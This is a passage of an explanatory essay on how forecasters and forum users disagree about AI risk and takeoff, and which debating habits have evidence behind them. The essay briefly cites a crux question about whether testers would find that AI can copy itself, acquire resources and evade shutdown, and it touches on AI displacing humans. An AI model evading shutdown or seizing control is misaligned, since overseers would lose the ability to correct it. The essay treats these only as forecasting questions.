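We need a single probability for "yes" to calculate whether the question would bring Alice and Bob closer to agreement. The researchers took the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which here gives about 27%. The expected gap is then 0.27 × 24.6 + 0.73 × 15.3 = 17.8 points, or 6% less than the present 19. The study measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, so its percentages differ a little from this calculation.

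The expected gap shrinks only because Alice and Bob disagree about how likely a "yes" is. If they agreed on that, their estimates would average 20% and 1%, and the expected gap would stay at 19 points as long as Alice remained more worried than Bob. A good crux therefore needs two people who agree on what each answer would mean but expect different answers. In one of the study's invented examples, two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 40% both think it is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. The first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%, so by 2030 they would agree almost completely.

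This also limits how far a consistent sceptic can expect to move. Someone who now assigns a probability of 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to assigning 1% later, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

### The cruxes they found

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four questions. The best crux for bringing opponents together was Alice and Bob's question of whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It was the top crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

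For the pair in the middle of the ranking, learning the answer would remove an expected 5.35% of the disagreement. The sceptic, "Blake", was at 0.2% and the concerned participant, "Yael", at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. With a combined 22% chance of a "yes", the expected gap is 21.7 points, only one point less than before.

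They also wouldn't meet in the middle. Most of the expected narrowing comes from a "no", which would make Yael somewhat less worried and leave Blake's view unchanged. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a "yes" had only a 1% chance.

The question closest to the takeoff debate was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI in some major field would fall 100-fold within a single month before 2030. At the threefold yearly improvement that several studies estimate, a fall that large would take about four years. Both groups tended to treat a one-month fall as a sign that AI was improving itself, and nearly everyone said it would worry them more. The median concerned participant gave it about a 15% chance and the median sceptic 2%. It would still remove only about 1.4% of a typical pair's disagreement.

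Many popular topics did even worse. For the median person in both groups, it made no difference whether American economic growth averaged 4% a year, whether AI risk became a partisan issue, or whether the government required testing of AI systems. The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. AI has since solved famous ones, far sooner than most participants expected. But by their own 2023 estimates, this would leave the median sceptic's estimate of the risk at 0.12% and make the concerned group slightly less worried. Anyone who cites the mathematics results to settle an argument about AI risk is using evidence that neither group thought would settle it.

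The answers to some questions would push the groups further apart. The most divisive question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the work of giving AI the intended goals, would halve their estimates of the risk. That would reassure the concerned group a lot, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. Sceptics cared much more about whether superforecasters changed their minds. Each group's most informative question was about people who already agreed with it. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests there is important new information, but it makes it hard for either group to persuade the other.

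### Did the method fail?

The method failed if its aim was agreement. Participants had money, moderators and months to work, but the concerned group's median still ended up more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'. A more generous interpretation is that the project showed where the groups disagreed. They expected similar things from AI eventually, but on very different timescales.

Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among sceptics. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low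 well-being.

| When a bad outcome from AI first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

The last row seems to show substantial agreement partly because the question changed. The sceptics' 2100 figure for the wider set of outcomes is more than 60 times their estimate for existential catastrophe, because the wider set includes lesser disasters. Nobody has a track record at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and many participants said they had little confidence in such distant forecasts.

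The gap between 2045 and 2450 is more informative, because it largely reflects a disagreement about takeoff. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before companies and governments adopted powerful AI. Concerned participants thought that human-level AI would speed up AI research and could act through people and computer systems without waiting for robots. Events before 2030 barely test these expectations, because both groups could see impressive AI by then and still disagree about what comes next.

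The two groups also had deeper disagreements. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from what humans had done to other large animals. The choice between these starting points often determines what people conclude in takeoff debates, so the two groups might have kept disagreeing even with perfect information about the next few years.

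The generous interpretation seems mostly right, but the study can't show that better cruxes don't exist. Ten minutes is very little time to forecast the end of civilisation, and with 11 people on each side, the ranking of many questions could be due to chance. People may also have understood a "yes" differently. Someone who already fears AI may picture an AI resisting a powerful government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic pictures a harmless program that only technically meets the definition.

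The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the results are weak evidence about how someone at 3% would argue with someone at 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* adds that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would bring them together, since they would already disagree less if there were. But they could disagree a lot because they expect different answers to one question, as the invented example about growth shows. The study also can't show which side should have changed its estimate, because nobody can check the estimates for 2100.

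### Trees of questions

Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together. To address this, the institute is asking AI experts, in its conditional trees project, for chains of questions in which each question depends on the answer to the one before. The aim is to find the tree of questions that is most informative about AI risk.

Alice's question can be the first in a small tree of questions. If testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, her estimate rises to 28%. Suppose she then asks whether governments will restrict such systems within a year. She gives that an even chance, and her estimate would fall to 18% if they do and rise to 38% if they don't. Together, the two questions remove nearly 4% of her uncertainty, almost twice as much as the first alone. The second question would be less useful to her without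 the first, because restrictions on harmless systems would barely change her estimate.

Each branch makes the forecasts harder to check, because we can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If testers never find the dangerous abilities, we won't learn whether Alice was right about the restrictions. AI could at least reduce the work of making the forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

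### A panel that answers again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Participants don't have to debate one another, so the panel can show whether groups converge as evidence arrives. The spring 2026 survey was the first to repeat an earlier question, a summer 2025 one about how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

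| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, mainly because superforecasters raised their forecasts. The gap between experts and the public grew. Superforecasters' median date for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as top professionals was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The two groups barely changed each other's minds in the tournament but now hold similar views on several questions about progress, and news about AI is the most likely reason. They may also have seen each other's published answers, and two surveys are too few to show a lasting trend.

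Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of those who answered both surveys, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The panel's experts, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as computer scientists, economists and technologists, are a much broader group than the concerned participants of 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) still described forecasts of catastrophic risk as varying "wildly", contrasting Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades with the panel experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

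The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey that May and June, showed more clearly where people's reasons diverge. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one that large. The concerned and the sceptics of 2023 had also disagreed about how well society would respond.

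The next survey, which ran until early July, asked about the benefits of AI and was reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Even if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. In 2023 the median concerned participant had given a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic 2%. The questions differ, but the answers suggest that a typical expert is closer to the sceptics on explosive growth. Such growth wouldn't settle the argument about risk. Across both groups in 2023, ten people said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight less worried, and four said it would make no difference.

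The panel's full reports are worth reading before you quote its headlines. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics found a mistake in how it described one question. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the summary of a later survey made superforecasters sound more confident in AI's forecasting ability than the full report did.

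The repeated question also barely tests views on takeoff, because AI could transform society by 2040 through steady progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey on whether AI that helps develop AI could set off an explosion in capabilities. Asking those questions again would be a much better test of whether people's views on takeoff are converging.

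## Adopt the habits and forum rules that have evidence behind them

Months of paid, moderated argument changed few minds about AI risk, so telling forum users to argue better is unlikely to help much. Some habits have good evidence behind them, but usually for only one benefit. A habit might make forecasts more accurate, help people understand one another or keep a discussion civil, but evidence that it does one of these is little reason to think it does the other two.

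### What studies of real arguments have found

Much of what researchers know about how people change their minds online comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum. Someone posts an opinion with their reasons, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 18,000 of these discussions. When at least ten people challenged the poster, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. A little back-and-forth was associated with success, but challengers who wrote five replies succeeded about once in 3,000 attempts, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more succeeded. Posters who are easy to persuade have usually given in by then, so this doesn't show that a sixth reply does harm, but it is still a good reason to stop after four or five rounds. Replies with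 links to evidence did better than similar replies without them, and replies with very intense language did worse.

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used a language model to label the strategies in replies from the same collection. Concession had the strongest positive association with a changed mind (a coefficient of +0.86 in their statistical model), followed by empathy (+0.39). Attacking the other person's assumptions or arguments (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48) had negative coefficients. Because the statistical model also included interactions with a forecast of each discussion's outcome, these coefficients are better for ranking the strategies than for estimating how much each one helps.

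The category for logic and evidence was slightly negative (−0.16), which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about links. Freeborn and colleagues warn that the category may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. Both studies are also correlational. People may concede a point more readily to someone who already sounds reasonable, and someone who sounds reasonable may have been easier to persuade anyway.

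Neither study measured whether the posters ended up with more accurate views. A friendly concession could help a bad argument for fast takeoff as much as a good one, so these results are some evidence about how to get people to consider an argument, but not about whether it deserves consideration.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast had said about AI risk. The models then compared optimists with pessimists to find "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two. On existential risk, 40% of the roots were about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about current facts, and 11% were about values. Claims about current facts were a larger share of all premises, at 39%.

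One of their examples is close to the takeoff debate. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about current technology. Four of their disagreements followed from different forecasts about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Exchanging news about the latest model won't do much to resolve disagreements like these.

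Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with fewer than a tenth of their factual ones. The models inferred the unstated claims by assuming that each speaker's argument was coherent, so the exact shares are uncertain. But asking "What makes you think the first would lead to the second?" takes very little effort, and it addresses the kind of premise the two sides most often disagree about.

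In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of news articles and tweets. One of the main disagreements they found was over whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge when companies add computing power. Koçak and colleagues found much the same division between optimists and pessimists about existential risk. The professionals also struggled to keep up with the news and to talk about AI with people outside their own group, so some disputes may arise more because people have read different things than because they reason differently.

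None of these studies counts how often people switch between meanings of a term, extend a trend too far or appeal to an irrelevant limit, and no other study seems to either. Koçak and colleagues deliberately didn't judge whether arguments were sound. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) does judge three common arguments, but it reconstructs them in a plausible form without attributing them to anyone, so it can't show how often people make them. Anyone who claims that one side of the takeoff debate reasons worse than the other is relying on impressions.

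### Forecasting training and comparison classes

The strongest evidence for any of these habits comes from the Good Judgment Project, a group of researchers who entered forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how they randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some had about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for comparison classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others shared information and criticised one another's reasoning in online teams.

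The table gives Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of each question's life. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so halving their figures puts them on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

| Condition | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Team, no training | 0.165 | 0.160 |
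| Team, probability training | 0.150 | 0.140 |
| Teams of superforecasters | | 0.095 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by 10% in the first year and 8% in the second. Teams did about 18% better than untrained individuals in both years, and trained teams did 25% to 28% better. The superforecasters scored much better still, but the researchers had picked them because they were the top 2% of the previous year's forecasters, so their score doesn't show how much elite teams would help ordinary people.

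The project repeated the training experiment for four years, and each year trained forecasters scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference on its own, so years of arguing about AI may not make someone a good forecaster.

The evidence for comparison classes on their own is weaker. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to say which principles they had used, and comparison classes were the only principle clearly associated with better accuracy. But forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so the best ones may just have used comparison classes more. Forecasts with the box ticked for reviewing past mistakes were less accurate than others, probably because people review their mistakes after making some, rather than because reviewing them makes people worse at forecasting.

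The questions were about geopolitics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. They stayed open for 102 days on average and had clear outcomes. The training may therefore help with a forecast of next spring's time horizon, but nobody has tested it on the pace of change after AI automates research. Team members also shared the goal of getting a good score and had extra training in constructive criticism. A forum thread has neither by default, though a few people who exchange and criticise forecasts in private could come fairly close.

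### Probabilities and public bets

Every forecaster in those experiments stated probabilities and received scores, so we can't tell from the results how much the scoring helped. Stating a probability is still necessary to learn who was right, and it can prompt people to do some research. The bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky is a good example.

Late in 2021, during their long argument about takeoff, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano changed his estimate a lot after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, and ended at 8%. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on it, said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as 16% exactly. Christiano explained in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that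 they were betting "epistemic credit" rather than money, meaning how much weight an observer should give each of them in future.

The amounts follow from the probabilities. An observer who starts by trusting two forecasters equally should multiply each one's weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened:

if an AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

if no AI wins gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1

Yudkowsky would therefore get twice Christiano's weight if he won, while Christiano would get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. In the units they used, that is one bit of credit for Yudkowsky or about an eighth of a bit for Christiano. The unequal stakes are fair because both thought a gold medal was unlikely.

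In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) gives both scores as 35 out of 42. One reader doubted that OpenAI's result met every condition of the bet, but the outcome clearly favoured Yudkowsky's higher number. His forecast was only a modest success, because he too had given the event a low probability, but both men did better than the 2022 superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%.

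We can learn much less about takeoff from the bet. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. With different problems, the same models could have missed gold or revealed a lot more about their abilities. Christiano had allowed for this sort of luck, saying he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. He also accepted that doubling the weight given to someone's views would be too much, because neither bettor had thought about the question very carefully. When the result came in, one reader had lost track of what the original disagreement was.

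Takeoff itself is hard to bet on. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but couldn't find a clean one that would be settled "before the end of days". Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, driven by automation. But Yudkowsky expected AI to destroy the world before such growth could happen, so he could win before 2045 only if the end was visibly close, and the winnings would then be of little use to him. Even without a catastrophe, a bet on 2045 ties up the stakes for two decades. People who disagree about takeoff usually have to bet on earlier events, such as how much AI is speeding up research in 2027. Each should say beforehand how much the result would change their view.

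### Double crux, restating a view and moderation

In double crux, a technique taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, two people search for a question whose answer would change both their minds. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly testimony from people who teach or use it. The closest thing to a test in the AI debate is the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which found few questions whose answers would bring opponents' views much closer together.

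Participants in that project also had to restate each other's views, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much this improved their understanding. Restating an opponent's view lets them correct a mistake before anyone argues against it, which is a reason to expect better understanding, though not more accurate forecasts.

The effects of moderation rules are hard to assess. On Change My View, moderators require posters to explain their opinion in at least 500 characters and to answer their challengers promptly, and they discourage low-effort posts. The discussions are unusually civil, but the rules may not be the cause, because people who join a forum with that name have already said that they might be wrong. Tan and colleagues note that some of the rules were introduced after the site began, and they leave the effects of those rules to future research. A forum could test a new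 rule itself by applying it to a random half of its threads.

The most promising rule to test in a takeoff thread might be that anyone who predicts a date must also give a probability and say what would count as being wrong. Moderators can check for both without deciding who is right about AI, whereas enforcing a ban on "bad reasoning" would require them to judge the whole dispute.

### Argument maps and the case against fixing debate

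An argument map is a diagram of an argument's claims that shows which ones support or undermine others. Scott Alexander, who awards grants through his blog, always turns down projects that would use such maps to improve online debate. He explains why in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (2026).

His first objection is that real arguments rarely break down neatly. Suppose someone opposes COVID lockdowns because they hurt the economy. Even if everyone accepts that, they can't tell whether a particular lockdown is a bad idea until they estimate the size of the harm and the benefits and decide how to weigh them. A diagram with an arrow from "hurts the economy" to "bad idea" leaves out these steps, and it may encourage people to point at one link and shout the name of a fallacy.

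He also thinks that arguments seldom depend on a false fact or a named fallacy. He recalls a panel on why people disagree about AI risk, where the best answer was that some trust a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others start by assuming that things rarely change very fast. Neither group is committing a fallacy. He also objects that hardly anyone wants the product. People online enjoy taking shots at their opponents, which sometimes leads to an argument, but few of them look for a longer, more careful one.

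Koçak and colleagues' findings fit his claim about facts fairly well. His claim about fallacies rests on his own experience, and readers could easily take it too far. People can weigh theory and history differently without making an error, but an argument can be weak without containing a fallacy listed in a logic textbook, such as one that extends a four-month doubling time for ten years.

The Society Library's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* accepts most of this and replies that maps are for onlookers. The Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public debates, had Claude rewrite the reply in Alexander's style as a joke. The reply compares a map to a trial record, which is more useful to judges and law students than to the lawyers who argued the case. The Society Library's map of the debate about Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments,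 claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. A map like that would have a separate place for each question that Alexander says a simple diagram hides.

The reply answers the objection about simple diagrams, but it also shows how much work a good map takes. The Diablo Canyon map took about 8,000 hours and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. The Society Library says AI has since made mapping much less work, and that it now builds maps ten times as large. It says a mediator, a senator and OpenAI's policy team are among those who have asked for its help. These requests are evidence of demand, but no trial has shown that people who use such a map make better decisions than people who read a good summary.

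Two people in a thread probably need only a numbered list of the steps in each argument. The list lets them leave a point and return to it later, and it makes conceding one step feel less like losing the whole argument.

### AI forecasters as a reference point

Two people who distrust each other's judgement can now ask an AI forecaster, which anyone can do without hiring a team of experts. An AI forecaster is usually a leading language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

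On short-range questions, the best AI systems are about as good as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the median of the superforecasters' forecasts on questions taken from prediction markets. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. It also only failed to find a difference between the best systems and the superforecasters, which is weaker evidence of parity than showing that there is no difference.

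Results from Metaculus point the same way. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. The contest wasn't over then, and de Neufville works with a company that makes one of the agents.

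None of this has been shown to work for questions about takeoff, most of which are conditional, long-range or both. A typical one is "If AI automates AI research, how fast will progress be a year later?" About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person.

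The institute is also studying causal questions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They can't rerun real events this way, and they can't score a forecast for 2040 until that year.

Human and AI forecasters have both been especially bad at predicting AI progress. Earlier this summer, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and it solved one in September. An AI forecaster is therefore a good reference point for claims about the next few months, but not for whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

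Asking an AI system is neutral only if the two people agree on the system and the exact wording before they see an answer. Otherwise each can try several wordings and post the answer they like best. Some of the companies that make these systems also have a financial interest in how fast people expect AI to improve, so asking two systems from different companies is worthwhile.

### One comment, rewritten

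The table grades the habits and rules by their best evidence, with the best supported first.

| Habit or rule | Evidence | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting training that includes comparison classes | Strong: random assignment over four years | Accuracy on questions settled within about a year |
| Sharing and criticising forecasts in a team | Strong: random assignment over two years | Accuracy on the same kind of question |
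| Consulting an AI forecaster | Good on short-range questions, little or none on takeoff | Accuracy |
| Conceding points and showing empathy | Moderate: correlations from one forum | Persuasion, and perhaps mutual understanding |
| Stating probabilities and betting | Weak: no trial of betting itself | The chance of finding out who was right |
| Restating the other view, double crux | Weak: testimony and one project without a comparison group | Mutual understanding |
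| Moderation | Weak: no comparison with unmoderated threads | Civility, probably |
| Argument maps | Testimony | Onlookers' understanding |

Here is an invented comment of a common kind, written in reply to someone who had argued that bottlenecks would slow AI research down:

> RSI is already here. AI writes 80% of Anthropic's code, so by the end of 2028 the labs won't need people and progress will go vertical. Forecasters have been too slow every single time. Anyone still going on about bottlenecks is coping.

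The same person could have written this:

> You're right that writing code is only part of AI research, and that people still choose the problems and check the results. If I've understood you, you think those jobs will still need people in 2028. I'd put about a 20% chance on AI doing all the research at one of the leading labs by the end of that year, as judged by METR or a similar outside group. In September OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, 18 months away. What AI company leaders promise tends to take one to three times as long as they say. If every delay in that range is equally likely, OpenAI has a 25% chance of getting there by the end of 2028. Another lab might be first, but an automated researcher might still need people to pick the problems, so I went down to 20%. If outside estimates of the speed-up from AI are still around twofold at the end of 2027, I'll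 drop to 10%. If they're well above that, I'll go up to 35%. I don't have a number yet for whether progress would then run away. What's your number for 2028?

The new version replaces "RSI" with a checkable claim and no longer treats the share of code as evidence that people will soon be unnecessary. It begins with a concession and a restatement, which may make readers more willing to consider it. The comparison class and the probability have better evidence behind them, but the calculation is crude, since Benjamin Todd's observation about company leaders covered promises for the next six months, and delays may be longer for harder goals. Readers can now see that assumption and dispute it, while the 'progress will go vertical' claim was too vague to correct.

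The two conditional estimates are consistent with the 20% if the speed-up has a 60% chance of staying near twofold, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 35 = 20. A reader who is nearly certain of a much larger speed-up can therefore see that they disagree with the 60%.

The rewrite is also several times as long as the original and much less fun to share, so it will probably get fewer upvotes on most forums. It suits a thread where at least one other person wants to know the answer.

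If the other person replies that their number is 2%, more rounds of argument are unlikely to move either of them much, but they can record both numbers and score them the way Christiano and Yudkowsky did. If AI isn't doing all the research at any leading lab by the end of 2028, the sceptic's weight relative to the commenter's rises by a factor of about 1.2 (0.98 / 0.80). If it is, the commenter's weight relative to the sceptic's rises by a factor of 10 (0.20 / 0.02).
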